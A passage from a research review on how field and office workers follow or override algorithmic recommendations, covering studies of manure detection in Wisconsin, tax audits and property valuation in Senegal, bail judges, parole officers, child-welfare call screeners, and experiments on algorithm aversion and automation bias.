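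Wang and colleagues argue that officials could have found significantly more failures by matching the number of batches to the scores. The likely gain looks modest. Among the places above the cut-off, a proportional plan would have put about 19 batches in farmers' markets and 3 or 4 in wholesale markets. Using the combined failure rates from both plans, it would be expected to find about 12 failures, compared with about 10 for the even spread. Most of the scores above the cut-off were close together, so following them exactly would not have changed the plan very much. (The paper also gives different scores for some places in its text, which makes this calculation rougher still.)

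### When the tool finds the wrong thing

Wisconsin's environmental regulator had a different problem with its tool, which could detect manure on fields but not whether spreading it there was illegal. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, tested a model that searches satellite images for manure on snowy fields, where it can easily wash into rivers and groundwater. State law generally bans the largest livestock farms from spreading liquid manure in February and March, and solid manure on frozen or snow-covered ground. Farms with fewer than 1,000 "animal units" are exempt.

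In February and March 2023, the researchers sent detections to two organisations, the state's Department of Natural Resources and the Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group. The department received 533 detections, all with a model confidence score above 0.5 and on fields where large farms had permission to spread manure at other times of year. Staff in its central office first checked the images and removed those that probably showed trees, buildings or other mistakes. Regional specialists then followed up on 123 by visiting the site or contacting farmers, and confirmed manure in 64 cases.

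The advocacy group tried to visit the site of every detection it received. Its 15 volunteers drove about 4,300 miles and reached 383 of 536 sites, or 71%. The department's follow-up rate was 23%. The volunteers could see the field from a public road at 284 of the sites and found manure at 93. They had agreed to check the model's output and had no other inspections to fit in, so their higher rate does not mean they trusted the model more than the department did.

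The clearest case of overriding in this trial was by central office staff, not the field specialists. The staff dropped about 410 detections, which made the specialists' work more efficient. Among the detections they kept, those with low confidence scores turned out to be manure as often as those with high scores, which suggests that staff were good at picking out the real ones.

But the screening also seems to have removed some real cases. By chance, the researchers had sent 57 detections to both organisations. Volunteers visited 24 of these that the department had not followed up and found manure at 8. This sample is too small to estimate how many cases the department missed, but such checks of rejected recommendations are rare. In their main analysis, the researchers assumed that everything staff screened out was a false alarm.

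The department confirmed manure in 64 cases but judged only 11 to be violations. It cleared 27 because the manure was spread before 1 February, about 23 because the farms were smaller, and the last few on technicalities. The researchers checked the 27 early cases against older satellite images. At least 18 had probably been spread by 1 February, but 5 seemed to date from February, and the other 4 were unclear. So the department may have excused a few farms too readily, but too few to change the overall result.

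Eleven violations was still far more than the one or two a year that the department usually found through complaints. But staff doubted that the tool was worth adopting unless it could distinguish illegal from legal spreading. One official told Wisconsin Watch that using it would not be worth the effort. Others thought that repeating the exercise every three to five years could remind farmers of the rules. The advocacy group was more enthusiastic, because it also wanted evidence of legal spreading that might harm the environment.

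This reluctance had little to do with whether staff believed the model. Both organisations confirmed manure at similar rates for detections with the same confidence score. The department wanted to find violations, and a satellite image could not show who had spread the manure. Earlier images could help rule out manure spread before February, but identifying the farm would still take local knowledge. One specialist ruled out a large farm because the manure on the field was solid and that farm produced only liquid manure.

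Similar tools may become more common. In 2026, ECOS, the association of American state environmental agencies, reported that states were exploring the use of AI to choose which sites to inspect. ECOS's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Protection*, which collected information from 37 state agencies, found that most were still at an early stage, mainly testing small tools to make their internal work more efficient.

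## When workers override, are their decisions better?

Workers' judgement has produced better results than a tool in some studies and worse results in others. Tax inspectors in Senegal found more evasion in the audits they chose than in those selected using a risk score. In one American city, 90% of bail judges got worse results than an algorithm when they overrode it. Such results are easier to interpret after working out how often a worker has to be right for overriding to improve decisions.

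### How often does a worker need to be right?

Suppose a tool recommends one of two actions, only one of which is correct. If a wrong override does as much harm as a wrong recommendation, overriding improves results only when the worker is right in more than half of the overridden cases. A worker who overrides 100 recommendations and is right in 40 cases corrects 40 of the tool's mistakes but replaces 60 correct recommendations with wrong decisions, a net loss of 20 correct decisions.

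Overrides can improve decisions even when the worker is less accurate than the tool overall. Suppose the tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the worker, deciding alone, would be right in 700. If the worker overrides the tool in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them, the overrides correct 60 errors and introduce 40, so the number of correct decisions rises to 820.

Errors rarely cost the same, though. Suppose that missing a violation does four times as much harm as a wasted visit. An inspector who is right in 40 of 100 overrides then does good or harm depending on the direction of the overrides:

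| | Tool says skip, inspector visits | Tool says visit, inspector skips |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from each correct override | 4 | 1 |
| Loss from each mistaken override | 1 | 4 |
| Net result of 100 overrides, 40 of them correct | +100 | −200 |
| Share that must be correct to break even | 20% | 80% |

The break-even share comes from a simple formula:

break-even share = cost of a mistaken override ÷ (cost of a mistaken override + cost of following a mistaken recommendation)

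As with the sawmills, when inspectors have a fixed number of visits, an override helps if the site they add has more to find than the one they drop.

### Tax inspectors against a risk score

The best evidence for workers' judgement comes from Senegal, where inspectors chose every tax audit until 2018. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme and a risk score was used to select the other half. Some were full audits, in which a team works at the firm's premises, and others were desk audits, which inspectors do alone from their offices.

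*How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same team, explains the score. The score compared each firm's tax declarations with outside records, such as customs data and government contracts, and checked whether they were unusual among similar firms. The researchers chose a formula that inspectors could easily understand. They avoided machine learning partly because they had few past audit results to train a model on.

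Audits selected using the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors, and they detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimated that even a machine-learning algorithm would have increased detected evasion only moderately.

These figures are revised from an earlier version, in which Bachas and colleagues reported differences of 18 percentage points and 89%. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* that a World Bank team re-ran the analysis behind the revised version. This confirms that the data and code produce the new figures, but neither the re-run nor the revised abstract explains why the old ones were so different.

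The first results were also less favourable to the inspectors. In the 2022 paper, inspectors demanded statistically equivalent payments under the two methods. In a 2024 seminar abstract, Brockmeyer still reported that both methods detected a similar amount of evasion, and that the score's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. None of these versions found that the score detected more evasion overall. It is therefore safer to conclude that the score failed to beat the inspectors than that it did about half as well.

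The experiment greatly reduces the problem of selective labels, because the official programme included firms that the inspectors had not picked. But inspectors did not carry out all of the audits selected using the score, and nobody knows what the missing ones would have found. Those missing audits are also the closest thing to overrides in the experiment. Otherwise, inspectors picked firms separately from the score, so the results compare the two sets of selections but do not show what happens when inspectors reject a recommendation.

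Inspectors may also have worked harder on the cases they picked than on those the score picked, as Bachas and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment did not change inspectors' pay or career incentives. An audit that finds nothing may mean that the firm was honest or that the inspector didn't look very hard.

The inspectors also picked bigger firms, with 50–80% more revenue on average. If a large firm and a small one evade the same share of their taxes, the large one owes more, so this preference probably explains some of the inspectors' advantage. Favouring large firms was sensible if the aim was to raise money, but it did not require private information, since a formula could do the same.

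### Pollution inspectors against chance

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in Gujarat, India, that compared the environmental regulator's choices of which firms to inspect with random ones. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, the sample was 960 highly polluting firms in three districts. A randomly selected group received extra inspections, with one guaranteed in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which firms in the group got them.

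This design deals with selective labels directly, because the random visits show what inspectors would have found at plants the regulator normally left alone. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own inspections did. The treated plants received about twice as many inspections as before, but their compliance improved only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model how the regulator chose plants. They found that half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

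Doing better than random choice is a low standard, and the trial did not compare the regulator's choices with those of a risk score. The researchers concluded that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The regulator's discretion was clearly valuable, but a tool with better pollution data might have done better.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

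The research that comes closest to a direct test of overrides is on bail judges, though they are office staff. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6, separately for the risk of missing court and of a new arrest. It recommended detaining defendants with the highest score for a new arrest and releasing everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

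Some of these overrides may reflect a judge's preferences. A judge who is more worried about crime than the tool's designers were will detain more people, even while agreeing with the tool about who is riskiest. To separate preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked whether those defendants committed more misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) than the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have.

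Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, who therefore had no chance to miss court or reoffend. The researchers got around this problem by using the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges within each shift. Suppose that judges who release 90% of the low-scoring group see misconduct in 14% of those they release, while judges who release 95% see it in 15%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 16% if everyone in the group went free. A judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm and a misconduct rate of 19% would have done three points worse than the algorithm.

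When the researchers replaced this step with only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by making their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the later journal version.

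The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about as much experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their use of private information seems to have set them apart. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

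The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no measurable improvement in their results.

Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10%, so it would be hard to let only those judges override the tool. Most field workers would be even harder to assess. A forest guard who picks a few planting sites a year, for example, would not build up a comparable record in a whole career.

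### Parole officers who chose stricter supervision

Parole officers in Georgia appear to have done better than the judges. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined people released on parole there between 2013 and 2015. A tool scored them from 1 to 10 and recommended one of three levels of supervision. The study focused on 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off between levels. Officers followed the recommendation for 74% of them, chose stricter supervision for 15% and looser supervision for 11%.

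When officers supervised people more strictly than the algorithm recommended, those people were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested within three years. Looser supervision than recommended made no significant difference, so those overrides may have saved staff time without increasing crime.

Unlike the bail study, this one has an outcome for every person, but only under the level of supervision the officer chose, so nobody can observe how the same person would have behaved under the recommended level. The people compared are more alike because they are close to a cut-off, and the paper describes officers as randomly assigned to parolees. But officers decided whom to supervise more strictly, so the overrides were not random.

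Assamidanov and Powell (who worked for the state's supervision agency) argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because officers would have picked people they considered especially risky. Their data don't clearly show that these people were riskier. Those who got stricter supervision had more past arrests for violence, but they were also older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, so some might have stayed out of trouble without it.

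Even if the stricter supervision worked, the officers may not have been good at choosing who needed it. Closer supervision might reduce reoffending for anyone who receives it, in which case random overrides would look just as successful. A fairer test, like the one for the judges, would compare the results of the officers' choices with the results of giving stricter supervision to the same number of people with the next-highest scores.

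### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

A technical fault in the risk-scoring tool used by Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline let researchers see whether office staff notice a tool's mistakes. In the first months after the tool launched in August 2016, its database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's real records, so it displayed the wrong risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been.

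Staff investigated 57% of the cases that the tool mistakenly flagged as very high risk, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

The investigations suggest they were right to do so. Among the investigated families with scores in that range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence covers only the cases staff chose to investigate, so it can't show how many serious cases they missed. For the other cases, where outcomes are missing, the study compares decisions with the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction.

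Staff could spot these mistakes because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether new staff who had always worked with a score would do as well.

A 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues accounted for the month, the type of allegation and the staff member who handled the call. It again found that staff appropriately overrode the tool in most cases, particularly when the score was too low. But it also found a slight automation bias when staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues warned that the fault had not affected cases at random, so staff may have been reacting partly to other differences between the cases.

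### Why better data can reverse the result

The Senegalese tax administration also took part in a trial in which an algorithm outperformed officials. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied a property census in Dakar, the capital, where officials went from building to building with tablets. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, the officials estimated each property's value themselves. In another 47, an algorithm calculated it from satellite images and features the officials had recorded. The researchers also tested a version that used only remotely collected data.

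Certified assessors valued 2,289 properties, and their valuations were the benchmark for all three methods. Assessors could value a property whichever method the administration had used, so there was no selective labels problem. The first algorithm reduced the average error by 45% compared with the officials, and the version without the officials' input reduced it by 56%. Officials had entered some features incorrectly, which made the first algorithm less accurate.

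The property officials did not see a recommended value, so they were not overriding one. But the trial helps explain why the tax inspectors did so well. The property algorithm learned from 4,916 professional valuations, while the audit score's designers had no comparable record of which firms were evading tax. Knebelmann and colleagues also describe the tax inspectors as highly skilled, whereas the property officials knew little about the value of expensive homes. The officials undervalued such homes even in an experiment where they worked from photographs and had nothing to gain from a low valuation.

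The audit experiment shows a smaller version of the same contrast. In the 2022 paper, the score was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion at firms for which outside records existed, and less likely at other firms. Such records were available for only about 28% of taxpayers.

### What workers know and what they stand to lose

Private information helps only if it predicts the outcome. In the Dakar experiment with photographs, officials valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired, although retired people's homes were not worth less. In the census, officials came much closer to the algorithm's accuracy when they had met the owner or the property was rented, presumably because they could learn something about the rent.

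A ranger following tracks or a guard testing the soil can add far more to a tool's data than the bail judges could. The judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. But being on site doesn't guarantee a better decision. The Boston restaurant inspectors, for example, passed over the restaurants with the most violations.

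Workers may also use their discretion for their own benefit. When Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr registered the Senegal audit experiment in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (2019), they weighed the value of inspectors' private information against the risk that inspectors would discriminate between firms. Selecting firms by score did not reduce corruption, but an inspector can take a bribe during an audit however the firm was selected.

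Blame can also affect overrides. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommendations to be lenient increased bail judges' lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences a judge could face for a decision. If an agency blames workers for mistaken overrides but not for following mistaken advice, they will override only when they are very sure. Most of their overrides will then be correct, but they will also follow some advice that they suspect is wrong and could have corrected. A high success rate for overrides may therefore mean that workers override too rarely.

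### What counts as a better decision

The same overrides can look good by one measure and bad by another. Senegal's inspectors did well on the amount of evasion found, but in the 2022 results they did no better than the score when evasion was measured as a share of a firm's turnover. At the child-welfare hotline, the 2022 reanalysis found that racial and economic disparities were substantially smaller when staff decided with the tool than they would have been under the tool alone, but an agency that cared only about predicting harm would not count this as a success.

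In Dakar, the algorithm was more accurate overall, but officials were less likely to overvalue the cheapest properties. If the government considers overtaxing the owners of these properties worse than other errors, Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and using the algorithm for the rest.

Bail was easier to study because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Forest guards have more than one goal, so whether a guard is wrong to give up a highly rated site to protect villagers' grazing depends on how much the forest department values the pasture.

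## What makes workers accept or override advice, and what changes it?

Forest guards had to meet planting targets, patrollers in Malaysia faced slopes too steep to climb, and American fire managers felt pressure to put out every fire quickly. In Pennsylvania, how often managers followed SILVAH-Oak varied with how they received its recommendation. These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from interviews or from comparisons in which several things differed at once. Researchers have also run experiments that change one thing at a time, though mainly on people in other jobs, such as caseworkers, lawyers, recruiters and factory workers.

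### Whether the tool seems useful

The Technology Acceptance Model is a common theory of why people take up new software. According to the model, people intend to use a tool if they think it will help them do their job (perceived usefulness) and will not take much effort (perceived ease of use). Other beliefs can affect this intention by changing how useful the tool seems. For example, a ranger who thinks a risk map is accurate will probably find it more useful.

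*Fostering adoption of conservation technologies* (Sintov, Seyranian and Lyet, 2019) applied the model to wildlife staff in Sumatra. The researchers and the conservation group WWF held a workshop to introduce PAWS, the patrol-planning software. The participants came from five organisations, including the national park service and the prosecution office, so some may not have been rangers. They heard lectures on PAWS and its benefits, discussed the difficulties of protecting wildlife, and played computer and board games based on the same theory as the software. They filled in a survey on the last day.

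Participants' average agreement with the statement "If I have access to PAWS, I intend to use it" was 5.89 out of 7. This intention correlated with perceived usefulness at 0.74 and with perceived ease of use at 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Both correlations fit the model. Participants were less positive about the quality of PAWS's output, which they rated at 4.91.

The survey is weak evidence that participants would use PAWS, because they had just attended a workshop about its benefits and were telling the organisers what they planned to do. There was no control group or earlier survey, so the workshop may not have changed anyone's mind. The correlation between perceived usefulness and intention to use PAWS could also be misleading, because participants who wanted to be polite would have scored both highly. Sintov and colleagues did not follow up to see what participants did later.

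Even a sincere intention to use a tool does little to predict whether a worker will override its advice. A ranger may open the risk map every morning and still patrol somewhere other than the areas it flags. The model is better suited to explaining why workers don't use a tool.

The survey also found that the more resistant half of the group was younger on average, although the researchers had expected older staff to be more resistant to new technology. Years of work experience made no clear difference. Younger staff may have worried more about losing control over their decisions, or had less trust in the models behind PAWS, and some participants' comments supported each explanation. The more resistant half also rated the workshop as less useful and important, so training may be less effective for resistant staff. But the sample was small, and resistance was only weakly linked to the intention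 to use PAWS, and that link could have been due to chance.

### Whether people have seen it make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is the wrong choice. Some forest guards had similarly seen ePSA reject sites where planted trees were doing well. Losing confidence in a tool after a mistake can be sensible, because the mistake is evidence about its accuracy. It becomes aversion when people switch to something less accurate, such as their own guess.

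People may override algorithmic advice because they care a lot about being exactly right. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviewed research on how people adjust computer forecasts, including a 2020 experiment by Dietvorst and Bharti. Participants preferred widely varying human judgements to an algorithm's steadier, more accurate predictions, because each extra bit of error bothered them less than the last.

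Suppose a tool's estimates of tree survival are always off by 10 percentage points, while a guard's are exactly right half the time and off by 30 points the other half. The tool's average error is 10 points and the guard's is 15. But someone who values a perfect answer, and sees little difference between a large mistake and a very large one, may prefer the guard.

However, people don't always reject algorithms. In another experiment in the review, participants forecasting soft-drink sales at a beach gave more weight to a statistical forecast than to temperature data. People can also be too confident in private information. In a 2011 experiment, participants kept adjusting forecasts in response to rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time and did not indicate how big the adjustment should be.

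The size and direction of an adjustment may indicate its quality. Feddersen describes a case study of a British pharmaceutical company, where office-based managers improved sales forecasts when they made large downward adjustments. Their upward adjustments, especially small ones, made the forecasts worse on average. A manager who cuts a forecast sharply may know about a specific problem, such as a supply shortage, while a small increase may reflect optimism or a wish to please colleagues.

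In a 2018 follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. This is encouraging for tools that leave the final decision to a field worker. A guard who can move a suggested planting site by 100 metres may be more willing to use it than one who can only accept or reject it.

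Greater acceptance doesn't guarantee better decisions. Feddersen asked online workers to adjust forecasts of real Walmart sales using one of three designs. The simplest showed only the forecast, the second also showed its parts, such as the long-term trend and the weekly cycle, and the third let users adjust each part separately. Showing the parts reduced harmful adjustments, but letting people adjust them led to the most harmful changes overall. Users were most satisfied with the simplest design, even though it didn't work best.

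### How scarce overrides are

Some overrides use up a limited resource. A caseworker who gives one family a scarce housing place cannot give it to the next, and an inspector who adds a visit has less time for others. In the model by Pokharel and colleagues, a worker with a limited number of overrides weighs using one now against saving it.

Their main theoretical result is that the best override rate depends on how the gains vary from case to case, not on their overall size. Suppose an inspector has two decisions left and one override. In one district, the inspector would find either two or four extra violations by overriding, with equal probability. Saving the override for the second decision would yield three on average, so the inspector should use it on the first if it would yield four, which happens half the time.

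In another district, an override would find one extra violation nine times out of ten and 21 extra violations one time in ten. The average is again three, but the inspector should use the override immediately only one time in ten. Doubling all the gains wouldn't change how often the inspector should override immediately in either district, because the value of waiting would double too. A worker who rarely overrides may therefore be saving overrides for exceptional cases, so a low override rate doesn't necessarily mean that the worker trusts the tool.

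The researchers checked the model only against St. Louis homelessness records from 2008 to 2014. The caseworkers in those records had no tool to override, and their decisions were compared with a reconstructed rule. After a week in which about four more households than usual left transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers would send someone to a shelter when the rule pointed to transitional housing were 19% lower. The odds that they would choose transitional housing when the rule pointed to a shelter were 10% higher, but this result was only marginally significant.

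The odds that a worker would depart from a recommendation also varied by day and month. Compared with Tuesday to Friday, they were 24% higher on Mondays and 24% lower at weekends. Compared with October, when the federal fiscal year begins, they were 30% lower in November and 41% lower in December. In the model, workers use overrides early when the gains from each are fairly similar, because waiting is unlikely to bring a much better opportunity.

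There are simpler explanations. Difficult cases may wait over the weekend for a full team on Monday, and caseworkers would place more people in transitional housing when it has room. Pokharel and colleagues use the link with free places only to check that the data are consistent with their model, and they present the calendar patterns as description. Testing the model properly would require giving workers different numbers of overrides and seeing how they used them.

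### How supervisors will judge the result

Employment caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg changed their behaviour after seeing an algorithm's predictions, although their beliefs changed very little. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed an experiment from October 2013 to February 2014 with 86 caseworkers, who were office staff, and 3,183 people who had recently lost their jobs. The caseworkers estimated how long each person would be unemployed, then saw an algorithm's prediction for a random half of the cases. The aim was to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

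About three months later, the caseworkers gave new estimates, which had changed in both groups as caseworkers learned how each job search was going. Estimates fell by about eight days more when caseworkers had seen a prediction, but this difference could be due to chance. Both estimates were available for only 37% of cases, and three months is a long delay for measuring a reaction.

Caseworkers hardly moved their estimates towards the algorithm's predictions, and they had good reason not to. The predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Following the algorithm more closely would probably have made their estimates worse, so their small adjustments need not indicate algorithm aversion.

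The predictions affected who got attention. When the algorithm predicted no more than 90 days of unemployment, caseworkers who saw the prediction were about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting with the jobseeker within a month. These jobseekers were also about 7 points more likely to find work within three months. Caseworkers gave no clear extra attention to people with long predicted unemployment, whom the programme was supposed to help.

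Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. If the algorithm predicts 60 days and the person is still unemployed after 120, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little. If it predicts 200 days, the caseworker has an excuse. The increase in meetings was largest, at about 13 points, when both the algorithm and the caseworker expected a short period of unemployment, so the target was strict but looked achievable.

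A general preference for easy cases is a less likely explanation, because without the algorithm, caseworkers did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. However, the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, so it did not test the role of blame directly. The researchers found little change in training programmes, sanctions or the number of job applications required.

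A tool's recommendation could protect workers from blame or expose them to it. Albright's bail judges seem to have used recommendations to protect themselves from blame for lenient decisions, while the Swiss predictions exposed caseworkers to blame by giving supervisors a standard to judge them against. A patrol map might excuse a ranger for missing poachers in a valley marked as low risk, or make the ranger look negligent for missing them in one marked as high risk.

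In the Swiss project, too, most caseworkers at first refused to complete the questionnaire that the algorithm needed, which they found slow and repetitive. Participation improved only after supervisors made it almost compulsory. The initial refusal fits the Technology Acceptance Model's emphasis on ease of use, and it happened before the caseworkers had any predictions to reject.

### Designing advice around likely overrides

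If workers often change a recommendation in the same way, developers can build that change into the software. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, a study in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Software there recommended which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items. Workers departed from its recommendations for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing overall.

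The researchers identified two reasons why workers departed from the recommendations. Sometimes workers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they were unable or unwilling to follow complicated instructions exactly, and often took a larger box instead. The researchers trained a model to predict when this would happen and adjusted the recommendations for those packages in advance.

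They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Among the packages the model had flagged, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The time saved matters more than the increase in adherence, because software can always increase adherence by recommending what workers would have done anyway.

The new software may also have wasted some space by recommending larger boxes for many of these packages. With the old software, workers had managed to use the recommended box for about 70% of them.

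PAWS's developers did something similar by hand when they redesigned patrol routes to suit the terrain. The warehouse trial is stronger evidence because it was randomized, but its method would be hard to copy in a forest. A warehouse produces enough data to predict what packers will do, while a guard may choose only a few planting sites a year. Forest departments would probably learn more by asking guards why they rejected a site.

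### Explanations that workers can check

An explanation could help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested this on factory workers at Siemens and on American radiologists. The factory workers each examined 200 pictures of electronic products for defects, and the radiologists 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the picture that most influenced the score.

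| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on pictures with a problem and pictures without one. In both experiments, people who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone, while those who also saw the heatmap did slightly better than the AI. The heatmaps did not slow them down.

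Factory workers became better at both following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, while radiologists became more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The radiologists' decisions still improved overall because most of the advice was correct. If the AI were right on 80 of 100 X-rays, radiologists would, at these rates, make about eight more correct decisions by following good advice and one fewer by rejecting bad advice.

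Factory workers may have found the heatmaps easier to check because they also had a picture of a faultless product and could see whether a part was missing at the highlighted spot. A shadow on an X-ray is more ambiguous, and highlighting it may just make it look more suspicious.

If ePSA had shown a guard that it rejected a site because villagers used the land heavily, the guard could have checked with the villagers. A list of the 300 or so measurements behind a WhereToPlant rating would be much harder to check, and might persuade guards without helping them find mistakes. A forest department could test this by showing a random half of its guards the main reason for each rating.

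### Suggestions and automatic decisions

Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested software that replaced managers' choices and software that only made suggestions. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 95 legal analysts, office staff who handle cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules. Managers assigned cases to 39 randomly chosen analysts. An algorithm assigned cases to the other 56, spreading the work evenly and giving priority to urgent cases. The researchers also displayed suggested completion dates on randomly chosen cases, which analysts could ignore.

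Analysts finished about 40% of the 1,405 cases by the end of 2023, the agency's target date. Automatic assignment reduced this share by about 5 percentage points, and suggested dates increased it by about 4. Both effects are uncertain because they were significant only at the 10% level, and only after the researchers adjusted for differences between cases and analysts. The true effect of automatic assignment could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a 10-point reduction. Neither change had a detectable effect on fines or appeals.

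Managers seem to have done better because they knew their staff. When managers assigned the cases, experienced analysts were 15 points more likely than others to get a complex one, compared with 3 points under the algorithm. The algorithm could not have matched 34 of the analysts to suitable cases, because the agency had run it before hiring them.

A better algorithm might therefore remove some of the managers' advantage. The agency already had records of each analyst's experience, which the software could have used for existing staff. It would be harder to record how well someone writes or copes with deadlines. The managers in the trial also had fewer analysts to think about than usual, which may have helped them make better choices.

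Suggested dates increased timely completion by about 5 points when managers had assigned the cases and by less than 1 point when the algorithm had. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, but it might mean that suggestions work best alongside human judgement. Analysts may also have done the cases with dates first and delayed the others, in which case the dates would have changed the order of the work more than the amount.

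The managers could not override the algorithm's assignments, so the trial did not test a decision-support tool for assigning cases. Letting managers revise a draft from the algorithm might have worked better than relying on either the algorithm or the managers alone.

### Does a better tool make people careless?

Workers who trust a tool may stop checking it, so a more accurate tool could in theory lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this idea in the early 2020s with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 CVs for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The CVs were based on people who had taken an international maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

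Some recruiters had no help. Others got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. The table shows the results for the last 32 CVs, after a practice period, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Almost perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
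| Time per CV | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed it more often and spent much less time on each CV than those with the 75% accurate one. They scored slightly worse on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Dell'Acqua concluded that the better AI made them less attentive, and that organisations may sometimes get better results from a less accurate tool.

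The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The difference on the ten-point measure was only borderline significant, and the difference in correct decisions, 75% against 74%, could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI also spent about as long on each CV as those with no AI. The weaker AI may instead have made people work harder.

Overriding the AI too often did more damage than following it too often. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI rejected its advice on 26% of CVs, although it was wrong on only 15%. Accepting every recommendation would have made 85% of their decisions correct, 11 points more than they managed. Even recruiters told that their AI was right more than 99% of the time rejected its advice on 15% of CVs. Experienced recruiters gained less from this AI than inexperienced ones did.

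The 53% figure for the weakest AI is also surprisingly low, because recruiters who ignored it completely would have matched it about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Some may have become so suspicious of the AI that they looked for reasons to disagree.

Agencies should therefore be cautious about using this experiment to justify a less accurate tool. Rangers or inspectors might still become careless with a very accurate tool, particularly over months of use, but the experiment could not test this because the recruiters worked for only about an hour.

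### Which factors have the strongest evidence?

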